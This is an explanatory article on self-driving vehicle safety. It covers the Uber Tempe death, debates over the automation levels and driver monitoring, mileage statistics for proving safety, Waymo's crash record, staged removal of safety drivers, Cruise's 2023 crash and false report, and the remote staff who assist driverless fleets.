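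Uber had removed several other protections. It switched off the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking in automated mode, partly because the Volvo's radars used the same frequencies as Uber's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with its braking system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in the result and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, but a British research centre also found in a track test that the system would avoid the collision or greatly reduce the car's speed.

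Until late 2017 Uber put two employees in each test car, one to watch the road and one to take notes. It then gave both jobs to one person so that it could run more cars. Cameras filmed the safety drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the videos. In the eleven months to February 2018 they caught 18 drivers breaking the ban on phones, retrained nine and dismissed nine. The true number may well have been higher, because supervisors usually checked only after someone had reported a problem. Uber's test division had over 1,000 employees but no safety department.

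The NTSB named the safety driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, although it also wrote that people are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's crossing while impaired and Arizona's lax supervision of testing.

### Do the SAE levels encourage bad designs?

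In *Unsafe At Any Level*, Canellas and Haga (2020), two engineers who had studied automation in aviation and the military, blame the driving automation levels for part of this problem. At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed, and the driver performs "the remainder" of the driving. They consider this a textbook case of the leftover tasks Bainbridge warned about. Nobody has to show that those tasks make sense together or that a person can do them.

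They compare the driver to a member of a two-person team in which only the other member, the automation, has the instructions. The automation may stop without notice, and the driver must then finish the job immediately. If the team fails, it is entirely the driver's fault.

Canellas and Haga's main example is Walter Huang, who died in March 2018 when his Tesla hit a highway barrier in California. Tesla said the crash could have happened only if Huang had not been paying attention, despite the car's warnings. Canellas and Haga reply that scientists had known for decades that people stop paying attention when they only monitor automation. They argue that a designer can be liable for an accident if scientists had already linked that kind of accident to a precaution the designer did not take. They also cite a survey of 1,212 owners of cars with driver assistance, many of whom were willing to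 look away from the road or do other things while using it.

SAE International's defence is in the standard itself, where it calls the levels a classification that "is not a specification and imposes no requirements". A car can be classed as Level 2 with excellent driver monitoring or with none at all, and the definition does not require manufacturers to leave the driver without support. Thomas Sheridan, who originated the idea of levels of automation in 1978, has said he never meant them as a prescription for design. Canellas and Haga quote this against the US road safety regulator, which adopted SAE's categories, but it also supports SAE's defence.

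That defence is right about what the standard says, but the levels assign a role without establishing whether anyone can perform it. A motorist who has stopped watching still counts as the driver, so a manufacturer can easily say that he failed at his job. A regulator that uses the levels therefore needs a separate test of whether ordinary drivers can do what the design requires of them, which renaming the levels would not provide.

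Canellas and Haga make a weaker case about how dangerous Level 2 is, because they discuss six fatal accidents involving automated vehicles but do not compare crash rates with and without the systems. Tesla claimed that its system made drivers safer when they used it properly and stayed attentive. That could be true without the system making the average driver safer.

### Gradual automation, or no watching driver at all

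Manufacturers have responded to this problem in two ways. Some add automation gradually while the driver keeps watching, and others try to go straight to a car that doesn't need a driver to watch it. Google's car project chose the second approach after it found that employees using its highway driving system stopped paying attention to the road.

The gradual path produces useful experience. The manufacturer can sell the car before the software can handle everything, and may learn about a situation the software manages badly each time a driver takes over. Drivers also learn what the system can do. Rail and aviation have similar reasons for a mixed stage, as in the conversion of Paris Line 1 and EASA's plans for the "smart cockpit".

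But as people become familiar with a system and see how seldom it fails, they may relax before it is reliable enough to justify that, as the Tempe driver's 73 uneventful loops suggest. The NTSB also found driver inattention and overreliance on automation in two crashes of Level 2 cars, in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and Culver City, California, in 2018. The mixed stage in Paris did not carry the same risk, because nobody on the driverless trains had to be ready to take over within seconds.

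The second path avoids asking customers to do a job that people do badly. But the company has to automate the fallback before it can sell anything, so it earns little until then. It may also have to restrict the car to a small operational domain, as current robotaxi services do.

This path also needs a driver who watches, because somebody has to supervise the cars while engineers develop them. Uber's system in Tempe was designed to do all the driving on its routes, and the death there happened during the kind of testing that any company on this path is likely to need. But the person watching is an employee, so the company can train her, limit her hours, put a colleague beside her and check whether she is doing the job. Uber trained its operators and limited their hours, but it had stopped putting a second person in the car. A car manufacturer can do very little of this with millions of customers.

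Automation can also be introduced gradually by having the person drive while the machine watches. Volvo's emergency braking and the Garmin system that lands a small aircraft when its pilot cannot both work this way. The driver stays in practice, and the machine does the constant monitoring. She gets less rest than in a car that steers itself, and false alarms remain a problem. As a first step, though, this arrangement makes much better use of what people and machines are each good at than having the person watch the machine.

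### Does driver monitoring repair the weakness?

Bainbridge's paper mentions a 1981 proposal to use a computer to check where an operator is looking. After the Williston crash, the NTSB asked six manufacturers of Level 2 cars to find better ways to detect whether drivers were engaged and alert those who were not.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it installed a camera system to monitor the safety driver. If the driver looked away for several seconds, the system immediately sounded an alert and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also put a second employee back in the car, kept Volvo's emergency braking on and changed its own software so that the car would brake hard even when it could not avoid a crash.

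Monitoring of this kind would very probably have caught the behaviour in Tempe. The safety driver looked down 23 times in about the last three minutes before the crash, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds. A system that responded during her 26.5-second glance, more than 20 minutes before the crash, could have ended the trip. The NTSB said only that Uber's changes as a whole "begin" to address the company's poor oversight. Uber made them all at about the same time, so no one could tell from its later record how much the camera contributed.

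A driver acting as the fallback has to pay attention, but a camera measures only where the driver is looking. A driver can face the road while thinking about something else, much as Bainbridge's operators could fill in a log without noticing the numbers. An alert also has to come early enough. At 44 mph a car travels nearly 200 feet during a three-second glance, so a system that waits that long to alert the driver leaves the road unwatched for a dangerous distance, even when it works as designed.

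Monitoring also doesn't give people practice. Bainbridge suggested letting operators take the controls for a short time in every shift or, failing that, training them on simulators. Airlines can require this of pilots, but motorists generally have no simulator or instructor. They can keep in practice by driving, but they will do less of it as the assistance becomes more useful. A camera in the cockpit of Air France 447 would also have shown nothing wrong two minutes before the autopilot disconnected, when both copilots were awake, discussing the route and adjusting the weather radar.

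## How much evidence is needed before the human can be removed?

If a person who only watches is a weak safeguard, a company may want to remove that person. It first has to show that the machine is safe on its own. The obvious evidence is the machine's accident record, but fatal accidents are rare even with human drivers. Americans drive roughly 100 million miles per road death, so a small test fleet could run for years before anyone learned whether it was more or less safe than human drivers.

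### Three divided by the accident rate

Suppose a fleet has a probability $r$ of a fatal accident in each mile, and what happens in one mile doesn't affect the next. Because $r$ is tiny, the chance of driving $n$ miles without a fatal accident is

$$(1-r)^n \approx e^{-rn}.$$

The usual 95% standard asks for a run so long that a fleet with rate $r$ would manage it only 5% of the time:

$$e^{-rn} = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad n = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{r} \approx \frac{3}{r}.$$

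A fleet that averages $r$ fatal accidents per mile has about a 5% chance of driving $3/r$ miles without one, and a more dangerous fleet has a smaller chance. A company whose cars have driven that far without a fatal accident can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that their true rate is below $r$.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, did this calculation for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They used the US rate for 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and counted each death as a separate event:

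$$\frac{3}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}.$$

NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, a release from the US road safety regulator, gives the latest official death rate as 1.02, for the first half of 2026. That raises the distance to about 294 million miles. But the first half of a year can look safer than the whole. In 2025 the rate was 1.05 for the first half and 1.10 for the full year, which gives 273 million miles. NSC's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026*, from the National Safety Council, a charity that counts deaths more broadly, gives 1.12 for the same half of 2026. The benchmark has also fallen over the years, from 1.73 in 1994, and much of that fall came from better-designed cars.

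A fleet that really is safer than human drivers can still fail this test. A fleet twice as safe would have at least one death within 275 million miles 78% of the time, and one ten times as safe would do so about a quarter of the time. With one death, the company needs about 435 million miles in total to make the same claim, and with two it needs 578 million.

Showing that a fleet is safer than human drivers takes much longer than showing that it is not far more dangerous. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet with a death rate 20% below that of human drivers would need to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the improvement with 95% confidence. Injuries are easier to study because they are about 70 times as common as deaths. Under the zero-event formula, a fleet would need to drive only 3.9 million miles without an injury, though few could do so.

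### What a large fleet changes

Kalra and Paddock imagined 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph, which would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. If 4,000 cars each drove 150 miles a day, they would need

$$\frac{275{,}000{,}000}{4{,}000 \times 150} \approx 460 \text{ days}.$$

The robotaxi company Waymo says it drives more than 4 million miles a week. At that rate, it would pass 275 million miles in about 16 months, but the 11 billion miles would take more than 50 years.

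Most evidence of unsupervised safety arrives after the company has removed the human, because miles count fully as evidence only if nobody is in the driver's seat. Before then, engineers can study each time a safety driver took over and reconstruct what the car would have done, but they can't observe it. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before release. They recommended simulation, focused tests of hardware and software, pilot services, and regulations designed to change as evidence comes in.

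### Software updates and new cities

The formula also assumes that the system and the way people use it stay the same. Lorenzo Strigini makes this point about the RAND calculation on an engineers' mailing list, quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. Driverless cars don't meet these conditions for long, because their makers keep changing the software and moving into new places.

Waymo's total rose by about 50 million miles between March and June 2026. If the company had released new software at the start of that period and then had no deaths, the formula would show only that the new version's rate was below 6 deaths per 100 million miles, about six times the human rate. Adding the earlier miles gives a much tighter limit, but only if the new version is at least as safe as the old ones. Updates usually fix problems, but one could introduce a serious fault.

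New cities raise the same difficulty. In Atlanta, average human drivers would have 0.22 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles, so a company needs to drive about 13.6 million miles without one to pass the test. Waymo had no such crashes there, but it had driven only 8.6 million miles, too few to pass. It also had none in Austin, where it had driven 21.1 million miles, more than the roughly 17.6 million needed.

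Less serious crashes give an earlier warning than fatal ones. In 50 million miles, average drivers in Waymo's cities would have nearly 190 crashes with an injury, while Waymo's cars, at their rate so far, would have about 34. If an update doubled that rate, the company would notice within a few months, but it might take years to notice a doubling in deaths.

### Waymo's record so far

Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes on surface streets with police-recorded crashes of human drivers in the same areas, giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It counts its crashes regardless of fault, including when someone runs into a Waymo car at a red light.

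| Worst outcome of the crash | Expected with average human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

The counts are calculated from Waymo's percentages. The ranges include only chance variation in Waymo's count, not uncertainty in the human rate, so the real uncertainty is greater.

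The biggest improvement is at intersections, where Waymo had 15 injury crashes between vehicles and average drivers would have had 404. Waymo had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with an expected 93. Rear-end collisions fell by only 48% and now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. In many of these, a person probably drove into the back of a Waymo.

Waymo produced these figures itself, although it published the method in peer-reviewed papers and lets anyone download the data. The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) uses the crash reports that companies must send to NHTSA, and counts only the crashes that researchers judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes over about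 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. TechSpot gives the rate as 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers. Allowing only for chance in a count of 64 crashes, the reduction could be between about 60% and 76%.

IIHS found an 81% reduction in injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's 82%. The agreement is reassuring, but both studies rely on Waymo's crash reports and mileage. IIHS also has some connection to Waymo, which quotes the IIHS chief research officer under the heading "Waymo Safety Research Partners".

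Insurance claims provide a third comparison, which takes some account of fault. A study of 25.3 million miles by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for human drivers, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). The reductions were still 86% and 90% when the comparison was with people driving recent cars with modern safety equipment, so newer cars can explain only a little of Waymo's advantage.

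No company other than Waymo has a comparable record for its cars, because companies have to report crashes but not miles driven. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) therefore compares the mix of crash types instead of crash rates. It covers every company that files reports, and its results are consistent with the large reductions in intersection crashes that Waymo found. But a company's mix of crashes could look reassuring even if its cars crash far too often.

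### How far to trust the comparison

A robotaxi fleet's crash rate should be compared with the public's rate of crashed vehicles, not its rate of crashes, because a robotaxi company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes. American police recorded 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles driven. Using 1.9 would make the company's cars look nearly twice as bad as they are.

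Waymo also raises the human injury rate because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. This correction is reasonable but uncertain. Without it, Waymo's advantage would still be about three-quarters, rather than 82%. Missing crashes could change the serious-injury figure more. Waymo has counted only three such crashes and leaves out any for which it has not obtained a police report in time, so another three would double the count.

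The San Francisco results are the hardest to reconcile. IIHS found 35% fewer police-reportable crashes there, compared with 76% fewer in Phoenix, while Waymo claims a 90% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco. The IIHS and Waymo figures for San Francisco cover different kinds of crash and different years, so they could both be right. Streetsblog (2026) suggests that inconsistencies in what counts as police-reportable may explain the discrepancy. In Austin, IIHS found a crash rate 4% higher than that of human drivers, but the sample was small.

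Other objections concern how widely the results apply. Waymo's cars travel only on urban roads that the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). Waymo leaves freeways out of its comparison and has no results from cities with much snow. It also can't adjust for the time of day, though crash rates are higher late at night. These limits don't undermine the finding for the streets where Waymo drives, but they make the finding a poor guide to safety on snowy mountain roads.

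Streetsblog also objects that the average human driver is too low a standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, speeding or looking at their phones. Waymo replies that it wants to know how its cars change current road safety, and that nobody has good figures for the miles driven by sober, attentive people. Comparing its cars with the average driver answers the public-health question fairly well, but it doesn't tell a careful driver whether she would be safer riding in a Waymo.

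In January, Zipper (2026) argued in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* that the evidence was still inconclusive, and that there were better ways to prevent deaths even if robotaxis were safer. The IIHS study came out six months later. There is now strong evidence that Waymo's cars do better than the average driver on injuries on the streets of the cities it serves. We still don't know whether they do better on deaths, or whether most other companies' robotaxis are safer than human drivers.

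### Can anyone compare deaths yet?

Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to compare deaths, and it reports them together with serious injuries. At the national rate of 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have about 2.8 deaths in 271.3 million miles. Even a fleet with no deaths over that distance would fall just short of the 95% standard, because an average group of drivers would have about a 6% chance of recording none. The national rate is also a poor match because it includes freeways and country roads.

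A low injury rate suggests a low death rate, particularly as Waymo's cars don't speed and have no driver who could be drunk. But fatal crashes could have different causes from crashes that cause minor injuries. Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence of what the system can do, but Waymo ran the simulation itself, and the simulation covers only the kinds of crash that people cause.

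### Three burdens of proof

Aviation regulators set a number. A failure that would destroy an airliner must be "extremely improbable", which guidance from the FAA and EASA interprets as about once in a billion flight hours. The figure comes from a rough budget. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them. The regulators assumed that an aircraft might have 100 possible faults of this kind and gave each an equal share:

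$$\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} \times \frac{1}{10} \times \frac{1}{100} = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000{,}000} \text{ per hour}.$$

Showing through flight alone, with 95% confidence, that a fault occurs less than once in a billion hours would take about 3 billion hours without the fault, so engineers calculate the rate from the failure rates of the parts. If each of two computers fails once in 100,000 hours, both should fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. This calculation works only if the parts fail independently. The speed probes on Air France 447 did not, because the same ice crystals could block all of them at once. The method is also poorly suited to software that makes a bad decision when nothing has broken, as in Uber's fatal crash in Tempe, where the software did what its designers had written it to do.

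Railways rely more on the test of an equivalent level of safety. France calls its version GAME, short for "globalement au moins équivalent", and applies it to the system as a whole. The test suits a metro because a regulator can go through the driver's duties one by one. It is much harder to meet when a person's contribution is difficult to list, and EASA's study of lone pilots failed to show equivalence.

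American carmakers certify their own vehicles. NHTSA does not approve a new model before it goes on sale, but can investigate it and demand a recall afterwards. The federal standards developed around equipment such as brakes and airbags, and a car can meet them even if no one has examined how well its software drives.

Some developers fill this gap with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Waymo's starts from the goal of no "unreasonable risk", divides the possible hazards into groups and sets criteria for each. The company checks every new software version against these criteria before release. This deals with software updates better than mileage does, because the company doesn't have to wait for crashes. But Waymo chooses the criteria and decides whether it has met them. The crash comparisons are valuable partly because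 they test that judgment afterwards, but IIHS says the present reporting system is not good enough to keep supporting them as fleets grow.

### Slightly better now, or much better later?

People go on dying in ordinary cars while automated ones are held back for better evidence. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and David Groves of RAND modelled road deaths under a policy that allowed automated cars once they were 10% safer than the average driver, and under policies that waited until they were 75% or 90% safer. In the long term, waiting did not save lives under any of the conditions they explored, and under some it led to more than half a million additional deaths. Over 15 years, the early policy led to fewer deaths under nearly all conditions, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*.

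Automated cars that are only slightly safer than human drivers would save few lives directly. The United States had about 36,600 road deaths in 2025. If automated cars did a tenth of the driving, they would save about 370 lives a year if they were 10% safer and 3,300 if they were 90% safer. Introducing them early saves hundreds of thousands of lives only if it also makes them spread and improve sooner. If a company could improve its cars just as fast in simulation, or with safety drivers aboard, far fewer people would die because of the wait.

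Nobody could check the 10% threshold in advance either. Showing that a fleet's death rate is 10% lower than the human rate would take about 51 billion miles of driving, by the formula in RAND's earlier study, and showing the same for injuries would take more than 700 million. A regulator who adopted the early policy would therefore be allowing cars onto the road that might be somewhat better or somewhat worse than human drivers, and monitoring the results.

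This debate is partly out of date for Waymo, because its injury record is already past the 75% mark in the cities it serves. The debate still applies to a new company with a few million miles of driving.

The public may not accept a small improvement in safety. Liu, Yang and Xu surveyed 499 people for *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019). Respondents would tolerate self-driving cars only if they were four to five times as safe as human-driven ones, and half wanted a risk about a hundred times lower than the present one. Survey answers may not predict what people will ride in, but one death in Tempe kept Uber's test cars off the road for about nine months, at a time when around 100 Americans a day were dying in ordinary traffic.

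Some of this caution is reasonable. Alcohol was a factor in 41% of the fatal crashes in Kalra and Paddock's figures, so a sober driver who switched to a car only 10% safer than average might well increase her risk. A fault in shared software can also recur in thousands of cars, unlike the faults of one bad driver.

Waymo's cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than average drivers, which makes them about 5.6 times as safe on that measure. This is just above the range that Liu and colleagues' respondents required. On IIHS's broader count of police-reportable crashes, Waymo's cars are about three times as safe, which is below that range.

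## How are cars and trucks losing their drivers, and who still watches over them?

Waymo removed the driver from its cars in steps, and built up its injury record after the driver was gone. Other developers follow roughly the same order. They test on a closed course, then on public roads with a safety driver. Next they remove the safety driver and carry only employees for a while, then invited riders, then anyone who pays. They mostly add new cities, motorways and airports later. Each step changes only one or two things, so faults tend to appear while few people are exposed to them.

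A company that has removed the drivers from its vehicles still employs people who help the vehicles from an office. Some companies have had to put a person back in the vehicle, and one gave up its robotaxis.

### Waymo's steps

Google's car project, which became Waymo in 2016, practised on a former air force base in California, where staff could stage rare events. It then went through the later steps in one city after another:

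| Step | Phoenix area | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| Invited riders, with a safety driver | April 2017 | August 2021 |
| Nobody in the driver's seat, employees only | November 2017 | March 2022 |
| Driverless rides for the paying public | October 2020 | August 2023 |
| Airport | 2022 | January 2026 |
| Motorways, for the public | November 2025 | November 2025 |

Waymo took almost three years in Phoenix to go from first running cars with no one in the driver's seat to opening a public service. The same step took 17 months in San Francisco and two months in Miami, where Waymo first ran cars this way in November 2025.

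Driverless cars took longer to reach motorways. Employees began riding on them without a driver in January 2024, nearly two years before the public could. A motorway has no crossings and hardly any pedestrians, but it is harder for a car to stop safely there when something fails. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car at 65 mph needs almost seven times as much road to brake to a stop as one at 25 mph. A car that stops in a motorway lane is also in danger from the traffic behind it.

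### Tesla, Motional and Nuro

Tesla began its Austin service in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat, who was supposed to intervene but had no steering wheel or pedals. In December it tested cars without this monitor. In January 2026 it started carrying passengers in a few cars with no employee aboard but kept monitors in the rest of the fleet, according to Geo News' *Elon Musk's Tesla robotaxi expanded to Austin without human safety drivers*.

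Early riders noticed a second car following theirs. BGR's *Tesla's Robotaxis No Longer Have Safety Drivers In This US City* mentions claims that the monitors had moved into these trailing cars, though nobody has officially confirmed what the cars were for. If the claims were right, Tesla still had people monitoring its robotaxis.

Bonk (2026) reports in *Tesla's Robotaxi Fleet Might Finally Be Driving Around Austin Unsupervised* that the unsupervised part of Tesla's fleet seemed to shrink for a time, but that by August all 170 rides tracked in Austin over two weeks, in 54 different cars, were unsupervised. James (2026) reports in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* that Tesla announced in September that it had passed one million unsupervised miles, up from 380,000 in late July. Waymo, by comparison, drives a million miles in less than two days.

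Beijing's authorities issued permits for a similar series of steps. In 2022 they let companies leave the driver's seat empty if an employee sat beside it, and then let that employee move to the back. In March 2023 they allowed tests with no employee in the car.

Hyundai-backed Motional paused its commercial service in 2024 and cut about 40% of its staff after its co-founder Aptiv stopped funding it, according to The Next Web's *Uber relaunches Motional robotaxis in Las Vegas* (2026). When the service returned in March 2026, Motional put an operator behind the wheel to monitor the road.

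Motional and Uber announced on 2 December that they were removing the safety drivers from their robotaxis in Las Vegas, according to The Straits Times' *Uber, Hyundai-backed Motional remove safety drivers from Vegas robotaxis*. The cars serve only the downtown district, set pick-up points on the Strip, and some shopping and entertainment areas. Passengers whom Uber matches with a robotaxi can ask for a human driver instead.

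Nuro supplies the driving software for a robotaxi that Lucid builds and Uber plans to offer. Its test cars went through the following steps in about a year:

- In October 2025, people drove the cars by hand, according to Bloomberg's *Uber to Take on Waymo in San Francisco With Lucid Robotaxis* (2025).
- In December, Nuro began road tests with operators overseeing the cars, as PhocusWire (2026) reports.
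- From April 2026, Uber employees could book rides with a safety driver. The engineering fleet had 100 cars, according to The Next Web's *Uber and Nuro begin employee testing of a Lucid Gravity robotaxi* (2026).
- California then gave Nuro a permit to test without a safety driver in two counties at up to 45 mph, by day or night, Electrek reports.
- In November, Nuro and Uber announced tests with the driver's seat empty.

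Employees will be the first to ride in the cars with no one in the driver's seat. The partners had hoped to carry customers by the end of 2026 but now expect to start in early 2027, according to GeekRadar's *Uber’s Lucid robotaxi starts testing with the driver’s seat empty* (2026). In Houston, the same cars still have safety operators. GeekRadar also notes that safety drivers had the small duty of telling passengers why the car had stopped. A screen in the cabin now has to show, for instance, that the car is waiting for a pedestrian the passenger may not be able to see.

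### How many vehicles run without a driver?

Waymo had about 4,000 cars in 15 American cities at the start of December 2026, up from 3,000 in February. Bloomberg estimated in September that Waymo had more than 1,200 cars in the San Francisco area, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix (reproduced in Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*). Several newer cities had only a few dozen each.

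In October Waymo announced that it would open nearly 250 square miles of new coverage in five regions within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Waymo provided 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, or about 51,000 a day, according to figures from the state's utilities regulator (reported in Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). The cars had no passenger for nearly half the miles they drove.

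Waymo reportedly wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). On 2 December, The Straits Times still put the fleet at 4,000, so Waymo would have had to double it in four weeks to meet the first target. Even 20,000 cars would be fewer than one in 10,000 of the vehicles on American roads.

China's largest services were similar in scale a year earlier. Baidu said its Apollo Go cars were giving 250,000 fully driverless rides a week at the end of October 2025. Its rival Pony.ai ended that year with just over 1,100 robotaxis and planned to have more than 3,000 by the end of 2026.

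Driverless trucking is much smaller. Kodiak's trucks have carried sand for the oil industry in West Texas with nobody aboard since about the start of 2025, mainly on private roads. Like Rio Tinto's ore trains, they work in a remote place with little other traffic. Aurora took on the harder job of hauling freight on public motorways.

### Cruise after October 2023

In August 2023 California allowed Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour, but less than three months later Cruise had no driverless service anywhere.

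On the evening of 2 October, a human driver hit a woman crossing a San Francisco street, and the impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and began to pull the car out of traffic, a manoeuvre designed to make a damaged car safe. The car dragged the woman, trapped underneath, about 20 feet at up to 7 mph.

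This fallback added to the woman's injuries because the software had lost track of where she was. A human driver who had just hit someone would very probably have kept the car still and got out to look.

Cruise's staff met regulators the next day. They played, or tried to play, a video of the crash, but did not mention the dragging. California's motor vehicle department later said it had not seen that part of the video. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and two days later Cruise stopped driverless service in all its other cities. Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars, its chief executive resigned, and it laid off about a quarter of its staff. It later admitted filing a false report about the crash and paid a $500,000 fine.

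In 2024 Cruise went back almost to the start of the sequence. Employees drove the cars by hand in Phoenix, then supervised the software there and in Texas. That December, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise, and moved the work to driver assistance for its own customers, who still have to watch the road.

Regulators depend on a company's own account of what its cars did, and they had stopped trusting Cruise's account. The collision alone might not have ended the company, since Uber resumed testing nine months after the death in Tempe.

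### Aurora's observer

Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without a driver at the end of April 2025. About three weeks later, it put a person back in the driver's seat at the request of Paccar, the truck's manufacturer, because the truck contained some prototype parts. Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, wrote that the truck did not need the observer to be safe and that its software would still do all the driving. On some earlier trips, an observer had ridden in the back of the cab, so the change moved the observer to the front. Tesla's monitors may also have changed position, moving from the car itself to one following it.

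Aurora kept expanding with the observer on board. It added night driving that summer and a route between Fort Worth and El Paso in the autumn. In early 2026, it planned to remove the observer that year by switching to trucks from another manufacturer, International.

In February 2026 Aurora sent a US senator a detailed letter about its "driverless trucks" that did not mention the observer in the cab (Aurora, 2026). SAE International's definitions allow this usage because the observer has no part in driving or in the fallback. But this means a "driverless" truck can still have a person in the cab, and a freight company that wants to save a wage cares more about whether the cab is empty than whether the truck meets the definition.

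Cruise and Aurora put people back in their vehicles for different reasons. Cruise's cars had seriously injured someone and its regulator withdrew permission, while no one had reported a problem with Aurora's trucks. Even when a company and its regulator are satisfied that a vehicle is ready, a supplier can still have a person put back in the cab.

### What remote staff can and cannot do

Once empty, most of these vehicles have remote assistance but nobody watching them continuously. Aurora's letter was one of seven that companies sent in reply to Senator Edward Markey's questions about remote assistance. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, his office's report based on the replies, criticizes the industry.

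When a Waymo car meets something ambiguous, such as an obstacle it may need to drive around, it sends a request to an available human agent with the right certification. The agent looks through the car's cameras and answers a question or suggests a path, usually within seconds. The car's software remains in control, checks the suggestion against what its sensors detect and may reject it. In one of Waymo's examples, the car delayed following a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. After responding, the agent returns to a pool and takes the next request, probably from a different car. Waymo says its software resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent answers.

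The companies give their remote staff different powers:

| Company | What remote staff can do | Where they work |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths; a specialist team can prompt a stopped car to creep onto the shoulder at 2 mph | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines |
| Tesla | Advise the car, change its path or nudge it; as a last resort, drive it at up to 10 mph | Austin and Palo Alto |
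| Aurora | Give information and advice only | Texas and Pittsburgh |
| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest another path | Las Vegas |
| Zoox | Assess the scene and suggest a path | Several centres in the United States |
| May Mobility | Approve the car's plan or suggest another | Michigan |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | United States |

Tesla says it allows remote driving, which SAE International distinguishes from remote assistance, only as a last resort and only when the car is stopped or nearly stopped. This lets Tesla move a car out of a dangerous position without waiting for someone to reach it. Waymo had never used its 2 mph tool outside training when it wrote its letter.

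If nobody answers, most of the companies say the vehicle can handle the situation on its own. An Aurora truck, for example, would pull off the freeway. Motional may send field staff when nobody can resolve a problem remotely. Staff therefore still have to be near enough to reach a stranded car, as they do on a driverless metro.

Markey's office objects to the delay in the connection, particularly to the Philippines, where about half of Waymo's agents work. A message to or from the Philippines takes about 250 milliseconds each way, compared with 150 for agents in the United States. The extra tenth of a second matters little when an agent takes several seconds to answer and the car does its own braking in the meantime, though it would matter if the agent were steering at speed.

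A wrong answer from an agent is more worrying. Markey's office cites an NTSB investigation into a Waymo car that passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after an agent had given the car incorrect information. All seven companies had said their software would ignore dangerous advice. It probably can when its sensors detect the danger, such as a cyclist in the proposed path. But software that asks for help because it cannot interpret a scene may have no good basis for rejecting the answer.

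### How many cars does each helper serve?

Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes a "small army" of remote overseers. Waymo's team is fairly small. Its *Advice, not control* (2026) says that about 70 agents are on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per agent.

That ratio slightly overstates the number of moving cars per agent, because cars also spend time parked, charging and being cleaned. Waymo's cars drove about 4 million miles a week in that period, or 23,800 miles every hour. If a car averages 15 mph in city traffic, about 1,600 cars were moving at a typical moment, or 23 per agent.

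None of the seven companies would tell Markey how many requests for help their cars make per mile, the figure that would show how much the cars depend on remote help. Waymo says only that its rate has fallen. Motional says unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. This shows that its software got better at handling these obstacles relative to other problems, but because these figures are shares of requests, the total could still have risen.

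Cruise was more open in 2023, when its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, wrote that its cars were getting remote help 2% to 4% of the time. At 3%, one person could serve 33 cars if the requests never overlapped. Cruise had one agent for every 15 to 20 cars, which left some slack for busy moments.

### When every car needs help at once

On 20 December 2025, an outage in San Francisco cut power to as many as 130,000 customers and knocked out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo cars stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing, according to Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025).

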